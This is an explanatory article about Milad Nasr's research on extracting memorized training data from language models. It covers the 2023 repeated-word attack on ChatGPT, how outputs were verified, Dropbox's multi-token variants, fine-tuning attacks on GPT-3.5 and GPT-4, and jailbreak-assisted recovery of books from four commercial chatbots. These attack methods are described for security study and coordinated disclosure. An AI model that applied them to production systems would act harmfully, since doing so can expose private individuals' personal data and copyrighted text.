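# Milad Nasr on what training-data extraction implies for AI model security

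## Who Milad Nasr is and what his team extracted from ChatGPT

Milad Nasr is a computer scientist who works on the security and privacy of machine-learning systems. In July 2023, when he was a researcher at Google DeepMind, he noticed that OpenAI's ChatGPT behaved oddly if a prompt repeated one word many times. He and his co-authors investigated and found that an outsider could get the chatbot to reproduce thousands of passages from its training data word for word. They published the result that November in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), along with conclusions about how companies should test their models and what data they should train them on.

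Nasr earned his first degree in computer engineering at Isfahan University of Technology in Iran. According to his old university homepage, *Milad Nasr*, he began graduate study in 2015 at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, under the security researcher Amir Houmansadr. His papers listed on ML Anthology's *Nasr, Milad* date from 2021 to 2025 and often examine how much a trained model reveals about its training data. Several concern membership inference, which is working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Others concern differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the model, and how to audit whether that limit holds in practice.

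Nasr has since joined OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. MATS's *Milad Nasr*, his page at a programme that pairs newer AI safety researchers with mentors, lists him as a research scientist there. His MATS stream covers dangerous capabilities of models, especially those related to security, and better ways to evaluate safety and robustness. He was still at OpenAI in July 2026, when *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) described an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its own models. Nasr co-wrote it with colleagues including Eric Wallace and Christopher Choquette-Choo, who had both worked with him on the 2023 paper.

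His personal views are harder to establish because nearly everything on record about the ChatGPT finding comes from texts he wrote with others, and the press coverage added no comments from him. Dark Reading's *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data* quoted only the paper, while Iyer (2023), in *New Study Suggests ChatGPT Vulnerability with Potential Privacy Implications*, added outside commentators. The few lines describing his MATS stream are probably the closest thing to a statement by Nasr alone, and they don't mention ChatGPT. The conclusions of the 2023 work therefore belong to Nasr and his co-authors jointly.

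The paper ends with a list of who contributed what, so Nasr's role is clearer than his views. He first found that repeating a token produced surprising output, and he and Nicholas Carlini confirmed that the output contained memorized training data. They also ran the ChatGPT queries. Nasr built the infrastructure that generated terabytes of text from 17 other models, and he helped with the extrapolations, the manual web searches and the framing of the paper. Carlini assembled the comparison corpus and wrote the matching software. Jonathan Hayase found the effect on which the team based its tentative explanation.

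### Extractable and discoverable memorization

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or part of a word. It has memorized a passage of its training data if it can reproduce that passage word for word. Researchers have also studied looser definitions that count near copies, but Nasr and his colleagues counted only exact matches because a computer can search for those across very large collections of text.

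They distinguished two forms of memorization. A passage from the training data is *extractably* memorized if someone without access to that data can construct a prompt that makes the model output the passage word for word. The continuation of a passage is *discoverably* memorized if the model outputs it word for word when a tester who has the passage prompts the model with its opening. Suppose the training data include a web page with somebody's email signature. A tester who has the page can type in its first lines and see whether the signature follows. An attacker who has never seen the page has to get the signature out some other way, and only success at this counts as extraction.

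Before 2023, the two measures gave very different results. Tests that prompted models with the true openings of training passages suggested that many models had memorized about 1 percent of their training data. The best-known real attack, on OpenAI's early model GPT-2, had extracted 600 confirmed passages, roughly 0.00001 percent of the data. The gap may have existed because models recite far more readily when prompted with their own training text. Or attackers may have been extracting plenty of training data without being able to tell, since the GPT-2 team had to check candidates by hand with Google searches.

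Nasr and his co-authors separated these explanations by attacking nine models whose training data are public, so that a program could check every output. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and collected a billion tokens of output. The attack was old and simple, and verification had been its main bottleneck. It produced between several hundred thousand and several million distinct memorized sequences, depending on the model. On one of the models, GPT-Neo 6B, they generated several hundred billion tokens and recovered 35 percent of the sequences that an earlier test with true openings had flagged as memorized, plus 618 that the test had missed. Because of those misses, discoverable memorization as measured is only an approximate ceiling on what an attacker could get, though it is often treated as an actual ceiling.

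Later work listed on Milad Nasr's ACL Anthology page refines the definition by replacing its yes-or-no test with the probability that the model produces the target passage over many queries.

### The ChatGPT experiment

The nine open models were base models, trained only to continue text. ChatGPT ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an aligned model, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and decline some requests. Alignment hinders an attacker in two ways. A user cannot give a chat model half a sentence and have it continue directly, because the chat format makes every output begin as a new reply from the assistant. The model may also refuse or change the subject when asked to continue a passage.

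The older attack therefore extracted almost no training data. The researchers asked gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat random snippets and keep writing, and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02 percent of those tokens belonged to copied passages, the lowest rate of any model in the study.

They then turned to the behaviour Nasr had noticed. They asked the model to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It repeated the word several hundred times and then *diverged*, meaning it stopped answering as an assistant and began to produce text like a base model's. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied training data. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag such requests, and Dark Reading could not reproduce the output with the prompts it tried. Other extraction methods have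 emerged since, and *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) still describes extraction as a risk for commercial systems.

OpenAI had not published its training data, so the team needed a substitute to check the output against. They merged four large public text collections (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into a nine-terabyte corpus. Scanning the whole corpus for each candidate passage would have taken far too long, so they indexed it with a suffix array, a sorted list of every point where one could start reading the text.

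The paper illustrates the idea with the word "banana". Reading from each letter to the end gives six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Any string inside "banana" must be the beginning of one of these. To find "nan", a program compares it with the middle of the list, discards the first half because "nan" comes later alphabetically, and repeats the step until it reaches "nana". Each step halves what remains, so searching nine trillion entries takes only about 43 steps. The real index filled 45 terabytes, too much for one machine's memory, so the researchers split it into 32 parts and loaded them in turn. Building the index and running all the paper's searches took three weeks on a single large server.

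The team counted an output as memorized if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that also appeared in the corpus. A short match proves little, since two people can easily write the same ten words. To find out how long an accidental match might get, they looked for overlaps in news articles written after the newest large datasets were compiled. Leaving aside direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure for safety. They also discarded repetitive strings such as long runs of spaces or numbers. The team concedes that 50 is somewhat arbitrary. Other thresholds they tried changed the totals but left the ranking of models much the same.

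A match still shows only that the text was on the web and doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on it. For most passages, though, training is the likely explanation, because coincidence cannot plausibly produce 50 identical tokens in a row. The evidence is even stronger where the model emitted an exact bitcoin address and web links containing random strings of characters, because the ability to write fluent English would not be enough to produce them.

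### What the team measured and what it extrapolated

With $200 worth of queries, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of ChatGPT's training data. The model emitted training data 150 times as often as it had under the older attack, which works out to about 3 percent of its output. Several hundred passages were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000. The passages included the whole of Poe's "The Raven", paragraphs from novels, the abstract of an article in *Nature*, a lot of JavaScript, and contact details of real people. They also included boilerplate found on thousands of sites, such as copyright notices and alphabetical lists of countries. The figure of 10,000 is therefore a better measure of how much verbatim text came out than of how much anyone would have wanted to keep private.

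Nasr, Rando and colleagues published a later version of the work in 2025 as *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. It presents two attacks that undo a model's alignment and again reports thousands of recovered training examples.

The larger numbers in circulation are estimates. To guess how much more a richer attacker could get, the team borrowed from ecology, where researchers often have to count animals they cannot see. The simplest method is to catch and mark N fish, wait, catch K more and note how many of these, L, already carry a mark; the lake then holds about NK/L fish. This assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Memorized passages are not, since some come out far more readily than others, and the method would have undercounted badly. The team used Good–Turing estimation instead, which judges how much remains unseen from how often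 the finds so far have recurred. In the ChatGPT data 93 percent of the memorized strings had turned up just once, a sign that the supply was nowhere near running out. The method gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. (The unit differs from that of the 10,000 passages, since one long passage contains many such sequences.)

The paper calls this "likely an exceptionally poor estimate". On GPT-Neo 6B, where the researchers could run the extraction for longer, the method's estimate stabilized only after 500 million extracted examples, and from ChatGPT they had less than a thousandth of that. They therefore also estimated that if ChatGPT's output of new passages tailed off roughly as GPT-Neo 6B's did, the total would be hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text.

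The estimate depends mostly on that "if". ChatGPT was producing new passages faster than any of the open models, so it may well be too low, as the researchers expected. But the estimate assumes that a widely used commercial model of undisclosed size and training follows the same curve as a small open one, and nobody ran the queries that would test this. The paper's abstract is less careful on this point than its body. It refers to extracting "gigabytes" of training data from a list of models that includes ChatGPT, but the team had extracted only a few megabytes from ChatGPT.

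To check more directly how much their corpus had missed, the researchers cut 494 of ChatGPT's outputs into 50-token pieces and searched for each piece on Google by hand. They found 150 of the outputs somewhere on the web, against 70 in the nine-terabyte corpus, so the automatic method had missed about half of what the manual search found. Some of the difference may arise because the manual search accepted text that was "nearly verbatim". Even so, the gap is larger than one would expect from the paper's estimate that doubling the size of the corpus would reveal only about 20 percent more memorized text. That estimate assumes that the added text would resemble the text already there, and the manual search suggests that ChatGPT's training data included a fair amount that the four public collections lacked. Either way, the corpus undercounts memorized text, so the count of 10,000 is conservative.

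### Why repetition might release training data

Nasr and his co-authors offered an explanation for the divergence, which they said was a guess. Developers usually train a language model on many documents joined end to end, with a special marker at each boundary. The model learns that the text before a marker doesn't help predict the text after it, so it effectively starts over at each one. Typing that marker into ChatGPT might make it ignore the conversation and start writing a new document, as a base model would, but OpenAI blocks users from entering it. The team suspected that a word repeated hundreds of times has a similar effect.

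Their evidence comes from LLaMA 7B, a Meta model whose internal workings they could inspect. They fed it one token over and over and examined the "query" vectors in its last attention layer, which help determine what the model predicts next. They compared the vector at each repetition with the vector at the marker that opens a document. The two quickly became similar as the repetitions increased, which did not happen with ordinary text.

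The effect also depends on the word being a single token. OpenAI does not publish token probabilities for gpt-3.5-turbo, so the team measured this on the related model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. After about 250 repetitions of a one-token word, the probability of another repetition fell rapidly from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent. For words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99 percent after several thousand repetitions. The researchers could not explain the difference.

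The reset proposed by the marker hypothesis could explain how ChatGPT stopped behaving like an assistant, but not why so much of what followed was memorized text. LLaMA 7B also diverges under repetition, but it does not then emit training data. The team separately conjectured that OpenAI may have trained the model on the same data many times to get good performance from a model that is cheap to run. They found that more passes over the data made more of it extractable from smaller models, but they could not check whether OpenAI had trained gpt-3.5-turbo this way.

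## Why tests of the chat model missed the memorization

Before Nasr and his co-authors tried repetition, ChatGPT looked like the most private model in their study. Under the older attack, its rate of copied text was 0.02 percent, lower than even the 0.031 percent for the smallest version of OPT they tested, a weak model with relatively little training. Larger models usually memorize more, so it would be odd if ChatGPT had really memorized less than OPT.

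The alternative was that ChatGPT had memorized a lot of text but its alignment kept it from reproducing that text. Results from a sister model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, suggested this. That model follows instructions but isn't conversational, so it will continue a half-finished sentence. Under the same attack, 0.852 percent of its output tokens belonged to copied passages, about 40 times the chat model's rate. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI hasn't disclosed either model's size. OpenAI had also tuned the instruct model, so it is only a stand-in for the base model.

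Llama 2 allows a cleaner comparison because Meta released the 70-billion-parameter version both with and without alignment. In the 2025 version of the paper, Nasr and colleagues collected 1,000 completions from each. Memorized text made up 4.11 percent of the unaligned model's tokens and 0.0 percent of the chat model's. After the researchers trained the chat model a little further on 1,000 passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, its rate rose to 1.44 percent, which showed that the first test had missed text the model had memorized.

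### What an auditor can check

How easily an auditor can find memorization depends on what the developer has published. With Pythia or GPT-Neo, both the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the training data are public. An auditor can generate as much text as the hardware allows, look up every output in the actual training set, and also test for discoverable memorization.

LLaMA, Mistral and Falcon have public weights but secret training data. An auditor can generate unlimited text from them but must check it against a substitute for that data, such as the team's nine-terabyte corpus, which makes comparisons between models less reliable. Mistral 7B yielded 13 times as many distinct memorized sequences as Falcon 7B, a model of similar size and accuracy. Mistral may have memorized far more, or its training data may have resembled the corpus more closely. Nasr and colleagues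 thought a tenfold gap was too large for the second explanation alone, but they couldn't rule out that it contributed.

ChatGPT was harder still, because outsiders could reach it only through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI controlled the prompt format, which model versions were available and whether users saw token probabilities. It also charged for every token. The team had taken a billion tokens from each open model. Taking that many from the instruct model would have cost $2,000, so they collected a small fraction of that amount and extrapolated. They could not access the original base model at all, because OpenAI had not released it.

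### The same thousand passages in two models

Outsiders normally cannot run that test on ChatGPT because they don't have its training data. The team could, because their attack had just extracted thousands of passages. They took the 1,000 longest, removed the last 50 tokens of each, prompted the model with the rest, and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the ones they had removed.

The chat model completed 3.5 percent of the passages exactly and another 4 percent with at most about five tokens wrong. An auditor relying on exact matches would have missed about 965 of the 1,000 passages, although the same model had produced all of them word for word under a different prompt. The instruct model, given the same openings, completed 75 percent exactly and came within five words on 84 percent.

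When the chat model fails to reproduce memorized text, its replies don't look suspicious. In one example, the researchers asked it to continue a memorized sentence about the number of staff at the BBC. It replied that the user hadn't provided complete information about the staff total. That is a reasonable reply from an assistant, and a tester would have had no reason to suspect that the model could recite the original.

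These percentages compare two ways of testing and do not estimate how much either model memorized. The team chose the longest passages that ChatGPT had already emitted, so a random sample of OpenAI's training data would have given much lower figures for both models. But this selection doesn't explain the gap between 3.5 and 75 percent. If anything, it should have favoured the chat model, which had produced the passages.

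Nasr and colleagues inferred that the passages most likely came from pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk text. Both models had memorized the same passages, even though OpenAI had probably tuned them on different data. The team also inferred that tuning had left most of this memorization in place, presumably because tuning is so much shorter than pre-training. The original base model might therefore have been fairly easy to audit, and OpenAI had both that model and the data. The team suspected that OpenAI had run some privacy tests before launch, because it had described such analyses for GPT-4 and for the coding assistant Copilot, but no publication describes how it tested gpt-3.5-turbo.

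### How far one test can stand in for the other

The instruct model's result makes a case for testing discoverable memorization on something close to a base model. Whether that test predicts what an attacker could get is a separate question. The overlap on GPT-Neo 6B, where the attack recovered 35 percent of the passages that the test had flagged, bears on it directly. The full comparison covers 16,647 passages:

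| | Extracted by the attack | Not extracted |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed from its true opening** | 1,799 | 3,211 |
| **Not completed** | 618 | 11,019 |

The test had flagged 74 percent of the passages the attack recovered, so a developer who used it to predict leaks would have missed about a quarter of them. The developer would also have flagged many passages that this attack never extracted, although some of those may be passages that a better attack would extract. Nasr and colleagues considered this "reasonably tight", and they recommended the test to practitioners largely because it is much easier to run than a real attack.

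About 30 percent of the sample's passages were discoverably memorized, compared with the 1 percent or so that is typical of whole training sets, so the sample was evidently rich in text that models memorize easily. The overlap might be different for rarer text, such as one person's details on a single page.

### Counting attempts

The team suspected that the 618 misses came from how the standard test generates text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The test uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so each opening has one fixed continuation and a yes-or-no result. Commercial models often pick the next token partly at random, and a user who doesn't get the memorized text the first time can ask again.

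Nasr worked with Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues on a more realistic measure in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). In one example, they gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage and used greedy decoding to generate the next 50. The first 36 were right, but the correct 37th token was only the model's second choice, so greedy decoding took the wrong one and the output never returned to the passage. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

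The new definition has two settings, a number of attempts *n* and a probability *p*. A passage counts as extractable if *n* independent attempts from its true opening would reproduce it at least once with probability *p* or more. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *q*, all *n* fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the condition is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ ≥ *p*.

For the Pythia passage, where *q* is 0.162, an attacker needs 14 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. For a passage with *q* of one in a thousand, the attacker needs about 2,300. A tester can calculate *q* without making these attempts, by running the true passage through the model once and multiplying together the probabilities the model gives to each correct token.

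Hayes and colleagues applied the measure to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding, the standard test, extracted 1.3 percent of them from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling could extract up to 9.04 percent given enough attempts. For Pythia 12B the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 percent, so the standard test missed more emails in the larger model.

With enough attempts, a model might produce the right words by luck. To check this, the researchers ran the same procedure on emails that Pythia had not seen in training. Only 0.3 percent of the unseen emails had at least a 90 percent chance of being reproduced within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4 percent of the training emails, so luck explains very little of the result.

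The standard test can also exaggerate the risk. On Pythia 2.8B, the new measure matched the greedy rate only when an attacker who wanted even odds of extracting a passage had more than 17 attempts. When the attacker had fewer than ten attempts and wanted near-certainty, the rate was close to zero. A company that strictly limits queries may therefore expose less than its own test suggests, while one that allows unlimited queries may expose several times more. The standard test can also misrank models. Pythia 1B appeared leakier than GPT-Neo 1.3B on the standard test but less leaky on the new measure.

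The exact rates apply only to the Enron emails, which do not represent the training data as a whole. More broadly, an outside auditor needs the original passages to compute the measure, and needs the model's token probabilities to do so with little compute. Neither was available for gpt-3.5-turbo. The old yes-or-no test remains in use, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes it as the standard metric both in research and in developers' reports on new frontier models.

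### Testing the base model, the chat model and the product

Nasr and his co-authors concluded that the base model, the aligned model and the whole production system should all be tested, by outside organizations as well as the company's own staff and users. The thousand passages are the best argument for including the base model. But under the repetition attack, ChatGPT emitted memorized text at about three times the rate the instruct model had shown under the older attack. The prompts were different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but they do mean that testing only something close to the base model would not have revealed how much the product could be made to leak.

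The production system adds filters, query limits and a chat format. Any of these may stop an attack, but *Extracting books from production language models* found that they can also fail.

Ordinary use was a poor test for memorization. ChatGPT had around 100 million weekly users by late 2023, and the team knew of nobody who had reported that it emitted training data at anything like this rate. Nasr and colleagues note that several people discovered the repetition trick independently that August but did not realize the output was training data. Nasr's team needed almost three weeks and a public dataset to work that out.

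The researchers themselves raised an objection to testing base models. A base model trained on much of the internet can write hate speech, but this doesn't show that the finished chatbot will, because alignment is meant to prevent it. A company could fairly respond to a bad result on its base model by saying that customers never use that model.

The reply is a good one for hate speech, at least with ordinary users, but it is weaker for memorized personal data. One person who finds the right prompt can copy somebody's phone number and publish it, however the chatbot usually behaves. The thousand passages also show that the text was still in the aligned model and that an attacker could extract it. A base-model test is perhaps best treated as a list of what might leak. The developer then has to show that the aligned model and the surrounding system keep it from leaking, even when someone is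 trying to extract it.

### What outside auditors could see in 2026

Most outside testers in 2026 were still in roughly the same position as Nasr's team had been. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they often had only "black-box" access, which let them send prompts and read the replies, and even this was at the developer's discretion. Access to model internals and training data was "highly limited". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that prompting alone gives weak assurance because no sample can cover all possible inputs, so the result depends on which techniques the evaluator tries. For example, the measured rate at which ChatGPT emitted training data in 2023 rose 150-fold when Nasr's team changed the prompt.

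Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having independent outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the code as saying that companies should give evaluators adequate access, for example to logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities) and to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Both would help with a memorization test, but the code does not require evaluations for privacy in general.

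The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Skadden, notes that comparable laws in California and New York have no such audit requirement. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" to check whether the company complies with the act's rules on catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or other crimes, or a model escaping control. A model reciting someone's email signature falls far below that threshold, so an auditor could meet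 all the law's requirements without testing for memorization.

The European Commission has the strongest right of access. The European Commission's *Article 92*, part of the EU's AI Act, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when other information is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the act, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and can fine a provider that refuses access. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*.

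The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The access the Commission demands may include model weights, source code and the ability to inspect and modify the system while it runs, up to everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The regulation does not list training data among the things the Commission may request, but employee-level access could well include it, along with an unreleased base model. If one of the two grounds for an evaluation applied, the Commission's experts could use the data and base model to run the tests that Nasr's team could only approximate from outside.

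## How the flaw was disclosed, and why blocking the prompt did not fix it

On 11 July 2023 Nasr was working on attacks for an unrelated paper when he noticed ChatGPT's odd response to a repeated word. He and his co-authors did not understand what was happening until 31 July, when they first analysed the output and found long stretches of it in The Pile, one of the public text collections they later merged into their corpus. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and published it 90 days later, on 28 November.

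Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. They privately tell a product's maker about a flaw, wait a set time and then publish. The wait gives the maker time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it, and the deadline discourages delay. Nasr and colleagues cited the 90-day policy of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. They also sent their findings to the makers of the other models they had studied, including GPT-Neo, OPT, LLaMA, Falcon, Mistral and RedPajama.

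Before Nasr's team went public in November, anyone could have learned that repetition made ChatGPT misbehave. At least one of the outsiders who stumbled on the repetition trick in early August posted about it on Twitter, weeks before OpenAI received the draft. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) recount in *Bye Bye Bye* that security staff at the file-storage company Dropbox found in April 2023 that repeated sequences of characters could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions. Dropbox published this finding that summer but took the strange replies for hallucinations. Nasr's team held back the fact that some of the resulting text was training data, and without knowing that, an attacker had little reason to collect it.

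By November the team considered it safe to publish. As far as they knew, the attack worked on no other production model they had tested. They wanted to draw attention to the security of training data and to warn developers not to use language models for privacy-sensitive purposes "without extreme safeguards". But six weeks after publication, Dropbox got a version of the attack to work on GPT-4, and Nasr's team later found that Google's Gemini, which came out after the paper, also emitted training data in rare cases.

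### Exploits and vulnerabilities

Nasr and his co-authors expected the repeated-word prompt to be easy to block. OpenAI could train the model to refuse such requests or filter out any prompt that repeated a word many times. The researchers argued that neither measure would fix the underlying problem. They explained why using software security's distinction between a *vulnerability*, which is a flaw in a system that someone could attack, and an *exploit*, which is a particular attack that uses it.

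Their example was a website that looks up users by pasting whatever they type into a database command. Someone could type a command such as "drop table users" in place of a username and delete the list of users. The site's owner could install a firewall that rejects any request containing "drop table". This would stop that exploit, but the site would still treat what users type as commands, so an attacker could find another harmful one to send. To remove the vulnerability, the owner has to change how the program builds its commands so that the database never runs a username as a command.

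The exploit against ChatGPT was a repeated word. It relied on two vulnerabilities the team identified: the model had memorized a lot of its training data, and it could diverge. When the team tried repetition on 12 open models, all of them diverged, but they almost never emitted training data. The two Pythia versions emitted it in less than 0.05 percent of cases and LLaMA 65B in less than 0.14 percent.

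The analogy is weaker when it comes to fixing the problem. Programmers know how to prevent database injection, and a competent one can repair a vulnerable page in an afternoon. Nasr and his co-authors had no comparable fix for a finished language model, and they said that memorization and divergence would be much harder to understand and patch than the exploit. Later work could still test the distinction, because if OpenAI blocked repeated words but left the memorized text in the model, other people should have been able to extract it by other means.

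### What the first filter missed

OpenAI blocked repeated words, or at least repeated single tokens, but it is unclear exactly when. Breitenbach and Wood say in one passage that the filter came after the paper's publication and in another that it came when the paper was released. The earliest refusal they document is from 4 January 2024. Dark Reading's failed attempts in the week of publication fit the earlier date, but they are weak evidence because the attack could fail on any given try even without a filter.

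The filter perhaps matched the attack in the paper too closely. Nasr's team had found that only one-token words reliably made a related model stop repeating, so repeated single tokens were the obvious thing to block. On 8 January, Dropbox's engineers sent GPT-3.5 a prompt that repeated a two-token string, which they had found by chance during testing. The filter let it through, and the model replied with text from the online manual of a small programming tool.

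Breitenbach and Wood concluded that the model had memorized the manual because more than 100 tokens matched. But those tokens were spread over four sentences, and the longest unbroken match they list was 43 tokens. Nasr's team required an unbroken match of 50, so they would not have counted any of this text as memorized. Dropbox's conclusion is still probably right, since four nearly identical sentences from one web page are hard to explain otherwise. The matches are evidence that the filter had a gap, but they are weak evidence of how much text an attacker could have extracted through it.

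The next day a different two-token phrase made GPT-4 output part of the Book of Genesis. The text was very close to a 2016 edition of one English translation but not identical, and the same prompt did not always produce it. The Bible is also among the least surprising texts for a language model to have memorized. The fact that GPT-4 diverged matters more than what it produced, because Nasr's team had not got their own repetition attack to work on that model.

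Dropbox reported its findings to OpenAI on 24 January. OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication, soon confirmed that both findings were training-data extraction vulnerabilities, and by 29 January was rejecting prompts that repeated strings of several tokens. It let Dropbox publish in March, before the 90 days were up. OpenAI responded quickly and cooperatively, but its second filter expanded on the first only by recognizing more kinds of repetition.

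### Extraction by fine-tuning

The second attack that Nasr and colleagues described in 2025 used no repeated words, so a wider filter on repetition would not have stopped it. OpenAI let customers fine-tune its models, which means training them further on the customers' own examples. The researchers used this service to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 examples of continuing a text, much as they did with Llama 2's chat model. Afterwards the models completed any opening they received.

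They tried two sets of examples, one of ordinary documents from The Pile and one of passages that the repetition attack had already extracted from ChatGPT. They then measured the copied text in 1,000 completions from each model, leaving out anything that appeared in the examples themselves:

| Share of output tokens in copied passages | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Before fine-tuning** | 0.08% | 0.60% |
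| **After fine-tuning on documents from The Pile** | 4.27% | 4.8% |
| **After fine-tuning on extracted passages** | 16.87% | 11.35% |

The most effective version of the attack produced memorized text in almost a quarter of GPT-3.5's replies. It cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4, although OpenAI had given the team special research access to fine-tune GPT-4.

Fine-tuning also let the researchers choose what to look for, because a fine-tuned model will continue a particular document, while the repetition attack yields whatever the model happens to emit. They gave a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 the openings of excerpts from published books, without knowing which excerpts OpenAI had trained on. The model continued 4 percent of the excerpts exactly for at least 50 tokens. A fine-tuned GPT-4 reconstructed parts of several *New York Times* articles.

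The fine-tuning attack is better evidence for the distinction than the Dropbox variant, which used a second kind of repetition and could be just another version of the same exploit. Fine-tuning reached the memorized text by a different route, and a thousand short examples could not have taught the model all the passages it later reproduced. The researchers noted that OpenAI had patched their original attack while divergence itself remained, and they thought the fine-tuning attack would be harder to stop without significant changes to the service. They developed both attacks in late 2023 and early 2024, so the results show that the first filter left GPT-3.5's memorization in place, but not whether OpenAI reduced memorization in later models.

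### Low yields from Gemini

Google's models leaked much less under repetition. Nasr and colleagues collected 3,750 responses from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 44 percent of them diverged. Only 0.35 percent of the tokens in those divergent responses were copied training data, from 23 documents. The queries cost $113, or about $5 per document, compared with 2 cents or less for each passage from ChatGPT.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, describes a similar test on newer models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite diverged about 69 percent of the time, and the 2.5 models about 59 percent. Roughly 0.2 percent of the text they then emitted was memorized. If the tests are comparable, the newer models diverged more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro had, but an attacker would have gained even less from it. Divergence is apparently still common, but whether it matters depends on the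 text the model emits afterwards.

A low yield from repetition may reflect the method more than the model, so these figures don't establish that memorization was mainly a problem with one cheap OpenAI model from 2023. *Retracing the Past* (2025) describes asking a model to repeat a word as an unreliable way to make it diverge. In its tests, 22 percent of such prompts produced only the requested repetition, and when a model did diverge, it often produced something other than training data. The researchers looked for a better signal and chose runs of sudden spikes in the model's uncertainty about its next token. They then designed an algorithm to cause such spikes without asking for repetition.

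### Whole books from four products

Gemini 2.5 Pro had also memorized more than the repetition test would suggest. In August and September 2025, A. Feder Cooper, one of Nasr's co-authors in 2023, and three colleagues tested Gemini along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 for their paper *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. They counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

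The researchers recovered 76.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini 2.5 Pro for $2.44, including one passage of 9,070 words, and 70.3 percent from Grok 3. Neither model required a jailbreak, a technique for making a model ignore its restrictions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a known jailbreak on both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reproduced 95.8 percent of the book, at a cost of about $120. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4 percent before refusing to continue at the end of the first chapter.

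Most of the other results were much lower. The researchers tried thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States, and most runs recovered 10 percent or less. With one novel, the method failed on all four models. They chose most of the books because an open model was already known to have memorized them, and they used different settings for each product, so they did not intend the figures as a ranking. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four companies had finished collecting training data. None of the models could continue it, so the models had probably memorized the text they reproduced from the other books.

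The study supports the 2023 argument about memorization more than the one about divergence, because Gemini and Grok did not have to stop behaving like assistants. Assistants normally continue a text on request. The study also concerns a different risk. A popular novel exists in many copies online and the attacker already knows how it begins, while the 2023 attack could reveal a stranger's phone number to an attacker who knew nothing about that person. The Harry Potter result therefore does not show that these models would have recited private details.

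The researchers told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about the results on 9 September 2025, and all but xAI acknowledged the report. When the 90-day disclosure period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface by then, but the researchers did not say whether this was related to their report.

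### What blocking an exploit is worth

Filters are still useful. The 2023 attack was unusually cheap and needed no skill, and OpenAI's filter stopped people who had only read about it in the news from using it. Dropbox found a replacement by luck, and it stopped working less than a week after OpenAI heard of it. A fine-tuning attack requires an account and a set of examples, which gives the company a chance to notice it.

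Refusals also make extraction more work for an attacker. Jailbreaking GPT-4.1 to extract the Harry Potter book took 5,179 attempts, about 20 times as many as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers still got only one chapter in that run. They got more of the memorized text by starting again at later chapters, but this took more work and required them to have the opening of each chapter, and there are easier ways to get a free novel.

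A company can't easily tell how much harder it has made attacks, though, because it can measure only the ones it has thought of. OpenAI was probably right to block the prompt quickly, but it would probably have been a mistake to consider the flaw fixed once the prompt stopped working.

### How researchers report AI flaws now

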